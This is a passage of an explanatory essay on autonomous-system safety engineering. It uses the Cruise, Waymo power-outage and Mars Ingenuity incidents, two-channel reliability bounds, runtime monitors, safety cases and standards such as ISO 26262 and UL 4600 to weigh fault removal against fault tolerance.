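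Cruise updated the software and recalled 950 vehicles. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, largely because the company had not told regulators plainly about the dragging. Remote staff had connected to the robotaxi within five seconds of the impact, while it was still pulling over, but it didn't wait for their confirmation before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting could have prevented the dragging entirely. Koopman suspects that Cruise preferred its cars to move quickly because the public had criticised them for blocking traffic.

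### Too many cars asking for help

Waiting for a person is safer after a crash, but it can also fail if many cars do it at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened to its robotaxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city.

The cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog formed and some cars had to wait. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford's Center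 for Internet and Society (CIS) notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote support system handles each car separately.

Waymo gives no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays, but an invented example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Suppose 200 cars share ten remote workers, and each request takes 30 seconds. If each car asks for help once an hour, fewer than two workers are busy on average. In a power cut, each car might need help after every five minutes of driving. The 200 cars would then make 40 requests a minute if none had to wait, but the workers can answer only 20. Cars stop while they wait and make no new requests, so the system settles at about 100 cars driving and 100 stopped. Each car waits about five minutes for every five minutes it drives.

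Ten workers would be more than enough if the cars needed help at unrelated times. The power cut made them all need it at once, much as a shared design fault makes redundant programs fail together. To expose the problem, testers would have had to simulate the whole fleet and its remote workers during a large power cut, because each car behaved as intended and would have passed a test on its own at a dark junction. Waymo says the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment and had worked well in smaller outages, so that experience may have given it false confidence.

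During the outage, Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park. Afterwards it began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported the change within days of the outage. The update should reduce the demand for help in the next power cut, but it also removes some human checks. An earthquake or mobile network failure could still make many cars need help at once, for reasons the update doesn't cover.

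### A helicopter on Mars

Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so no one on Earth could help NASA's small helicopter Ingenuity during a flight. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built it, planned up to five test flights, but the helicopter flew 72 times.

Ingenuity tracked its motion with inertial sensors, whose errors grow over time. To correct them, it photographed the ground about 30 times per second and compared the positions of rocks and other features with their predicted positions. Each picture needed an accurate timestamp. On flight 6, in May 2021, the system lost one picture about 54 seconds after take-off, and every later picture had the wrong timestamp.

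If the timestamps on a helicopter's camera images were off by one picture, or a thirtieth of a second, its position estimate would be off by 13 centimetres at 4 metres per second. The helicopter Ingenuity kept correcting errors that didn't exist, so it swung back and forth and tilted by more than 20 degrees. It still landed safely within about five metres of its target.

Two design decisions saved Ingenuity. First, the engineers had given the controller a large stability margin so that it would stay stable despite considerable errors, including timing errors, although they had not predicted this particular fault. A correction that comes half a swing late pushes the wrong way and makes the swing bigger, but one that comes only slightly late still helps. Second, Ingenuity did not use the camera during the last part of a landing, so the wrong timestamps could not disturb its touchdown.

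Ingenuity's last flight, Flight 72 on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop to check the helicopter's systems after an emergency landing on the previous flight. It was flying over smooth sand ripples, and about 20 seconds after take-off its camera could no longer pick up enough features to track. Investigators think it most likely came down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and tilted so sharply that its rotor blades broke.

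Ingenuity's navigation system was designed for flat ground with plenty of texture, so the failure was mainly a lack of robustness rather than a broken part. The stability margin could not help because it allowed for errors in the camera's measurements, and the camera was now providing too few measurements. No other sensor could correct the helicopter's estimate of its sideways speed. A second kind of sensor might have helped, but extra weight makes it harder to fly in air about a hundredth as dense as Earth's.

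### What testing and tolerance could have done

The table compares the cases. The judgements about testing are speculative, because it is much easier to think of the right test after an accident.

| Case | Type of fault or situation | Could more testing have found it? | Effect of fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Development faults in predicting a pedestrian's path | Yes, by staging the crossing on a track | Did nothing: Volvo's braking was off and the operator was looking away |
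| Cruise, San Francisco | Development faults in classifying the collision and in the map | Probably, by testing the response to a collision with a dummy | Did harm by pulling over, then limited it by detecting the odd wheel speed |
| Waymo, San Francisco | A shared fallback with too little capacity | Probably, by simulating the whole fleet in a power cut | Helped cars through dark junctions, but blocked traffic when requests piled up |
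| Ingenuity, flight 6 | A timing fault in the camera system | Perhaps, by deliberately dropping pictures | Helped: the helicopter stayed stable and landed |
| Ingenuity, flight 72 | Ground outside the design conditions | The limit was already known, though perhaps not exactly where it lay | Did too little, because nothing could replace the camera |

In the three road cases, useful testing would have covered the fallback as well as the main software. Uber needed to test how often its operators were ready to take over, Cruise needed to test what its cars did after a collision, and Waymo needed to test how many cars its remote workers could help at once. These tests cost much less than driving millions of miles.

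However, these cases do not show that fallbacks usually fail. A fatal crash brings in police and investigators, while a car that detects a fault and parks safely may leave only an entry in a company's log. If a pull-over manoeuvre prevents a collision 99 times and injures someone once, the public will probably read only about the injury. Nobody outside Cruise knows how often its cars had pulled over safely, so the dragging shows that the manoeuvre can do serious harm, but not whether it did more harm than good.

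In most published successes, the researchers caused the problem deliberately. Hereau and colleagues, for instance, pulled an underwater robot off course by its cable. The robot detected that it had been too far off course for more than ten seconds, stopped its motors and floated to the surface. This was a real recovery in the water, but the researchers knew in advance what would go wrong. Flight 6 is unusual because the fault was genuine and the team published a detailed account of it even though the helicopter survived.

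Companies also control much of the evidence after a real failure. Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging. Koopman advises readers to assume that even the reports Cruise later commissioned present the company as favourably as possible. Waymo's figure of 7,000 dark traffic lights is useful because it counts successes, but the company didn't say how many cars got stuck. To estimate a fallback's coverage, outsiders would need a record like the gliders', which includes the missions that ended well.

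## How do fault removal and fault tolerance combine in a safety argument?

Developers with a month left before deployment can look for more faults in the delivery robot's planner or build a better fallback. Which is more useful depends partly on whether the fallback would handle the same faults that the search would find.

### Both approaches on the same programs

Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, applied five techniques to one set of programs. For fault removal, they used testing, static data-flow analysis (which can reveal variables that a program reads before setting) and code reading, in which a person works out what each piece of code does from the code alone. For fault tolerance, they used majority voting among the programs and run-time assertions, checks that programmers insert into their own code.

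*An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, covers the same five techniques. It reports that most of the faults it examined were each detected by only one technique, so the techniques overlapped little. It also concludes that voting cannot replace testing, because voting among untested programs may not improve the results enough for systems that must be reliable.

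The faults in the programs may explain why the overlap was small. *A Library of Failure Regions* (Shimeall, 1991) lists the known faults in eight versions of CONFLICT, a simplified combat simulation, and gives three conditions for each fault to affect the result: the input must make the program execute the fault, the execution must produce a wrong internal state, and that state must reach the output. For example, when commands become ready together, one version carries them out in the order it stored them, whatever their priority. This matters only if the stored order is wrong, and even then a later command can replace the result before the simulation ends.

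A person reading the code can notice this fault without running the program. An assertion can detect the wrong state even if a later command would have replaced it. A vote compares outputs, so it can detect the fault only when all three conditions hold.

Checks can also be faults. Six of the first dozen faults that Shimeall lists for that version are checks that reject valid input, including one that rejects any battle without a storm.

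Voting works better once testing has removed the obvious faults. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes 20 programs with 61 distinct faults. Seven were similar faults in different programs, and one such fault could affect as many as 14. Most of the shared faults were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification.

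Direct comparisons are rare. Lyu, Huang and colleagues, who had 34 teams write a flight program, call the available data limited in *An Empirical Study on Testing and Fault Tolerance for Software Reliability Engineering*. Unlike a street, CONFLICT contains no randomness. Every fault on Shimeall's list violates a written specification, so the experiment offers no evidence about situations that the specification omits. People also cannot read a neural network's weights as they would read code. The small overlap between techniques probably carries over to autonomous systems, since it follows from how the techniques work. The weak performance of voting is less relevant to a fallback controller, which does a simpler job than the controller it protects.

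### One reliable channel and one that may be perfect

Two versions of a program tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers can't multiply their failure rates to find how often both fail. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) derives a different product of probabilities that engineers can use.

The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, which makes it simple enough that engineers might claim it has no design faults.

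Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability *p*(A). Channel B is either perfect, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail, or imperfect, with probability *p*(B). Only an imperfect B can fail, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*(A) × *p*(B)

The multiplication is valid because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail, and would make an imperfect B more likely to fail too, but B was already perfect or imperfect when its developers finished it. If *p*(A) and *p*(B) are both 0.001, the two channels fail together on at most one demand in a million.

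If 0.001 were instead B's failure rate, the true figure could be a hundred times higher, as in the earlier example with a few hard inputs. The new bound allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

Perfection is a narrower claim than correctness because Littlewood and Rushby define it as the absence of critical failures. A perfect channel may still violate some minor requirement. Evidence for perfection can include a formal specification, good reasons to believe the specification captures the critical properties, a proof that the software satisfies it, and tests without failures.

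A probability of perfection is also useful for a single component that must never fail during its lifetime. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues describe this as one of two uses in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*. A monitor with a 99% chance of being perfect has at least a 99% chance of handling any number of demands without a design failure, whereas a monitor that fails on average once in a million demands has almost no chance of handling 10 million without one.

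The one-in-a-million bound is an average over what engineers don't know about B, which matters for a fleet whose vehicles all run the same B. Suppose the fleet meets a million demands a day. The bound then allows an average of one joint failure a day. B is probably perfect, in which case there are no joint failures, but there is one chance in 1,000 that B is imperfect, and then there could be up to 1,000 a day. An owner may reasonably care more about that possibility than about the average.

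### Doubts about the two numbers

Nobody knows *p*(A) or *p*(B) exactly, so an assessor has to average their product over all the values that seem possible. The result depends on whether doubts about one channel are correlated with doubts about the other.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that both numbers are 0.0001 and a 10% chance that both are 0.0091. Each number then averages 0.001, but their product averages about 0.0000083, about eight times the 0.000001 obtained by multiplying the averages. The doubts could be linked if one team analysed the hazards for both channels, because a hazard they overlooked would make both channels worse. An assessor who can't judge how the doubts are linked can assume the worst possible link. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) continues this cautious line of work on the same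 kind of system.

Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, three estimates are enough for a conservative bound. Besides one estimate for each channel, the assessor needs an allowance for doubt that affects both. If *c* is the probability that something such as a wrong safety requirement defeats both channels completely, then

P(both fail) ≤ *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*(A) × *p*(B)

If *c* is one in 100,000 and the other two are each one in 1,000, the bound rises from 1 to 11 in a million. Improving either channel would then do little to lower the bound until someone had reviewed the requirement they share.

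Shared inputs have a similar effect. Littlewood and Rushby mention an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. The cause was a poor algorithm for rejecting spikes in data from the sensors that measure airflow angle. The flight control software had diverse versions, but this algorithm had no diverse backup.

The formula also leaves out false interventions. A monitor's false stops can cause harm, and a good main controller can't prevent them, so engineers have to add a separate term:

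P(harm) ≤ *p*(A) × *p*(B) + P(false stop) × P(harm after a false stop)

If the monitor stops the robot needlessly in one crossing in 1,000, and one such stop in 100 leads to a collision, the second term is one in 100,000. That is ten times the first term when both probabilities are 0.001. (For simplicity, this treats every crossing as a demand.)

A *p*(B) of 0.001 will rarely be justifiable for a fallback on a public road. Sizewell's secondary system only has to shut down a reactor. The car in the earlier braking example also has a simple fallback, but the car still hits the obstacle on wet ground, so the fallback is imperfect unless something else ensures that the road is dry. For a system like this car, the formula is most useful for identifying which doubt matters most.

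### One assumption, from proof to test

Engineers have to verify the monitor and the fallback thoroughly, so they can concentrate their proofs there and use testing for the main controller. The proofs still depend on assumptions, some of which the vehicle can check while it drives. For example, it can check assumptions about road friction, but only within limits.

The braking proof applies only if the car brakes at the assumed rate *b*. In the earlier example, the monitor of a car travelling at 15 metres per second had to switch to the fallback 25.3 metres from an obstacle if *b* was 6 metres per second squared, and 44.6 metres away if *b* was 3.

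The car can't directly measure how much friction is available. Braking gently at 2 metres per second squared without skidding shows only that the road can provide at least 2. To find out more, the car has to brake harder, which is unpleasant for passengers and risky with another car close behind. The monitor can combine indirect signs, such as rain, temperature and small differences in speed between the wheels, and use the lowest braking rate that fits them. If the signs support only 3, the monitor can switch earlier or limit the car's speed to about 11 metres per second, at which 25.3 metres is enough again.

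The software should also record every hard stop in which the car's deceleration was lower than the value assumed in the monitor. Suppose a fleet collects 200 such records in its first winter, and engineers sort them by cause.

| Cause | Records | New test | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet leaves | 150 | Brake on wet leaves on a closed track | Assume a lower rate on streets with trees in autumn |
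| Metal tram rails | 40 | Start braking on dry asphalt and cross wet rails | Use the lowest rate along the whole stopping path |
| Worn tyres | 10 | Repeat the dry braking test with worn tyres | Replace tyres earlier |

For the leaves, engineers can keep the proof and change the value of *b*, because the proof covers every value. The rails are harder because the proof assumes that *b* stays constant during a stop, and on rails it drops halfway through. Engineers have to revise the model and prove the property again, then check that the monitor detects rails early enough. The worn tyres are a fault in the car that a mechanic can remove.

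After these corrections, the engineers run the old braking tests along with the new ones. The revised set still has a gap because the log contains only hard stops, so it misses slippery streets where no car has needed to brake hard. The engineers therefore can't treat the 200 records as a fair sample of the roads, and may want to measure some streets deliberately.

### When a good fallback hides faults

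When a fallback works well, developers may see fewer of the failures they would learn from. Suppose the delivery robots make 100,000 crossings a week. The planner tries to start an unsafe crossing once in 1,000 crossings, and the monitor blocks 99% of these attempts. The planner makes 100 such mistakes a week, but a robot enters the road unsafely only about once.

If an update doubles the planner's error rate, unsafe crossings rise from about one a week to two, which nobody could distinguish from chance after one week. Blocked attempts rise from 99 to 198, which is obvious. Developers therefore need to record what the planner requested as well as what the robot did. They also need this record to estimate *p*(A), because the robot's behaviour with the monitor on shows only how well the planner and monitor work together.

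Sorting the records takes work because the monitor blocked some safe crossings. Engineers who assume the monitor was right will change good planning decisions, but if they dismiss repeated alarms as false, they may miss a real fault in the planner.

Redundant hardware creates a similar problem. Suppose a robot has a spare computer that fails with probability 0.001 per mission, and nobody checks it. After 100 missions there is almost a 10% chance that the spare is dead, although the robot has worked normally throughout. A test before each mission would reveal a dead spare.

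Errors can also disappear inside the software. If the robot's range finder misses a litter bin and its camera corrects the map, the robot passes the bin without trouble. The disagreement between the sensors may be the only sign that water has got into the range finder, so it is worth recording even when the mission succeeds.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. It divides a main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence, and lists the assumptions so that an assessor can challenge them.

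For the delivery robot, the main claim might be that collisions at road crossings are acceptably rare within its operational design domain. The table shows a much shortened version of the argument.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner attempts an unsafe crossing on at most one demand in 1,000 | About 3,000 representative demands without a failure | Test streets that are quieter than the real ones |
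| The monitor and fallback prevent the attempts that remain | Proofs, and tests with injected faults | A wrong property, or a fault that nobody injected |
| The proofs' assumptions hold, or the robot detects that they don't | Checks of friction and visibility, with their detection rates | A change too sudden for the robot to detect in time |
| The planner and the monitor rarely fail for a shared reason | Separate sensors and power supplies, and counts of joint misses | A hazard that the analysis for both overlooked |
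| False stops rarely cause harm | Field records of stops and what followed | A move to busier roads |

Fault removal and fault tolerance each fill gaps that the other leaves. A few thousand test demands can establish a modest claim about the planner. The proofs support a strong claim about the monitor, under assumptions that the robot checks during operation. The claim about shared causes of failure is usually the hardest to support, because engineers have to argue that they haven't overlooked any.

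Developers want their argument to succeed, and a long document can make weak evidence look convincing, so an outside assessor should look for evidence against each claim. Developers can also decide in advance which field results would refute a claim. For example, if the log records 30 attempted unsafe crossings in 10,000 demands, the first claim in the table is almost certainly false, even if the monitor blocked all 30. The owners would then have to correct the planner, restrict the robot's use or show that the monitor is good enough to compensate.

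### What the standards require

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design isn't good enough for the situation, as with the dazzled camera. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in these vehicles, and UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for any autonomous product must address. For aircraft, ASTM F3269 describes runtime assurance, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning.

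| Document | Edition | Fault removal | Fault tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018; a third is in preparation | Testing against requirements, with measured code coverage | Detecting faults and reaching a safe state in time |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Finding and reducing hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown | Restricting or modifying the function, and monitoring it after release |
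| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Evidence for the methods the developer chose | An argument that covers faults, recovery and leaving the operational design domain |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Requirements for training data and for testing the trained model | Measures such as redundancy and monitors, and checks in use |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 | Thorough assurance of the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions | A monitor and switch that limit what the complex function can do |
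| EASA guidance | Second concept paper, 2024; proposed specifications, November 2025 | Control of data, training and verification, called learning assurance | Monitoring operating limits, with extra protection if too much risk remains |

These documents don't give the two approaches equal weight. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for the two highest of its four risk levels but strongly recommends testing methods, partly because carmakers could rarely use proofs when the standard was written. ASTM F3269 comes closest to Littlewood and Rushby's arrangement. It lets an aircraft use a complex function that nobody can fully verify, as long as simpler, well-verified parts keep the function's behaviour within limits.

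ISO 26262 also sets a target for hidden hardware faults, which do no harm until a second fault occurs. At the standard's highest risk level, the system or the driver should detect roughly 90% of them. The standard sets no such target for software, where a fallback can hide a planner's mistakes just as effectively.

UL 4600 gives little guidance on which techniques to use and sets no maximum crash rate. The developer has to choose a target and defend it, and an independent assessor checks the argument. This flexibility suits a new technology, but two companies can comply and end up with different levels of safety. UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep measuring in service whether their claims hold, which is the purpose of the log of blocked crossings.

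ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews within three years. EASA's concept paper is guidance, and the agency's 2025 specifications were a proposal for consultation. Both EASA documents cover machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them, but not the more advanced automation that an autonomous aircraft would need. A company developing such an aircraft therefore can't rely on them to determine what evidence it needs.

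### Where to spend the next month

The formula with *c* gives a rough way to choose between improvements. If *p*(A) is 0.001, *p*(B) is 0.1 and *c* is 0.00001, the product of *p*(A) and *p*(B) is 0.0001, ten times *c*. Halving either factor halves the product, so the cheaper improvement is better.

Early in development, fault removal is usually the better choice. Many faults are still easy to find, and correcting them in the planner also reduces how often the robot depends on its fallback. Demonstrating a failure probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001 takes about 6,000 failure-free demands instead of 3,000. A simulator can run these quickly, but the results are useful only if engineers trust the simulator. Removal is also the only remedy where no safe response exists. For example, if the robot can't stop safely in the middle of a road, an alarm raised there comes too late.

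Later, improving fault tolerance becomes more useful relative to removing more faults. Strengthening the claim from one failure in a million demands to one in two million takes another 3 million failure-free demands, and a software update can make the earlier ones less relevant. The remaining faults are rare, and some involve situations that nobody has thought to test. A fallback can handle many of these faults without anyone identifying them first. Improving the fallback may mean adding a sensor that works in fog or giving the car a way to leave a motorway lane.

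Most of the work needed to lower *p*(B), however, is fault removal in the fallback. Engineers have to prove its properties, inject faults and test its response after a collision, which Cruise did not do. If the fallback is already in place but hardly tested, this work is probably the best use of the month. Once *p*(B) is down to 0.01, the product equals *c*. Reviewing the shared requirements and sensors is then as valuable as further work on either channel, and a second fallback built on the same requirements would not reduce *c*.
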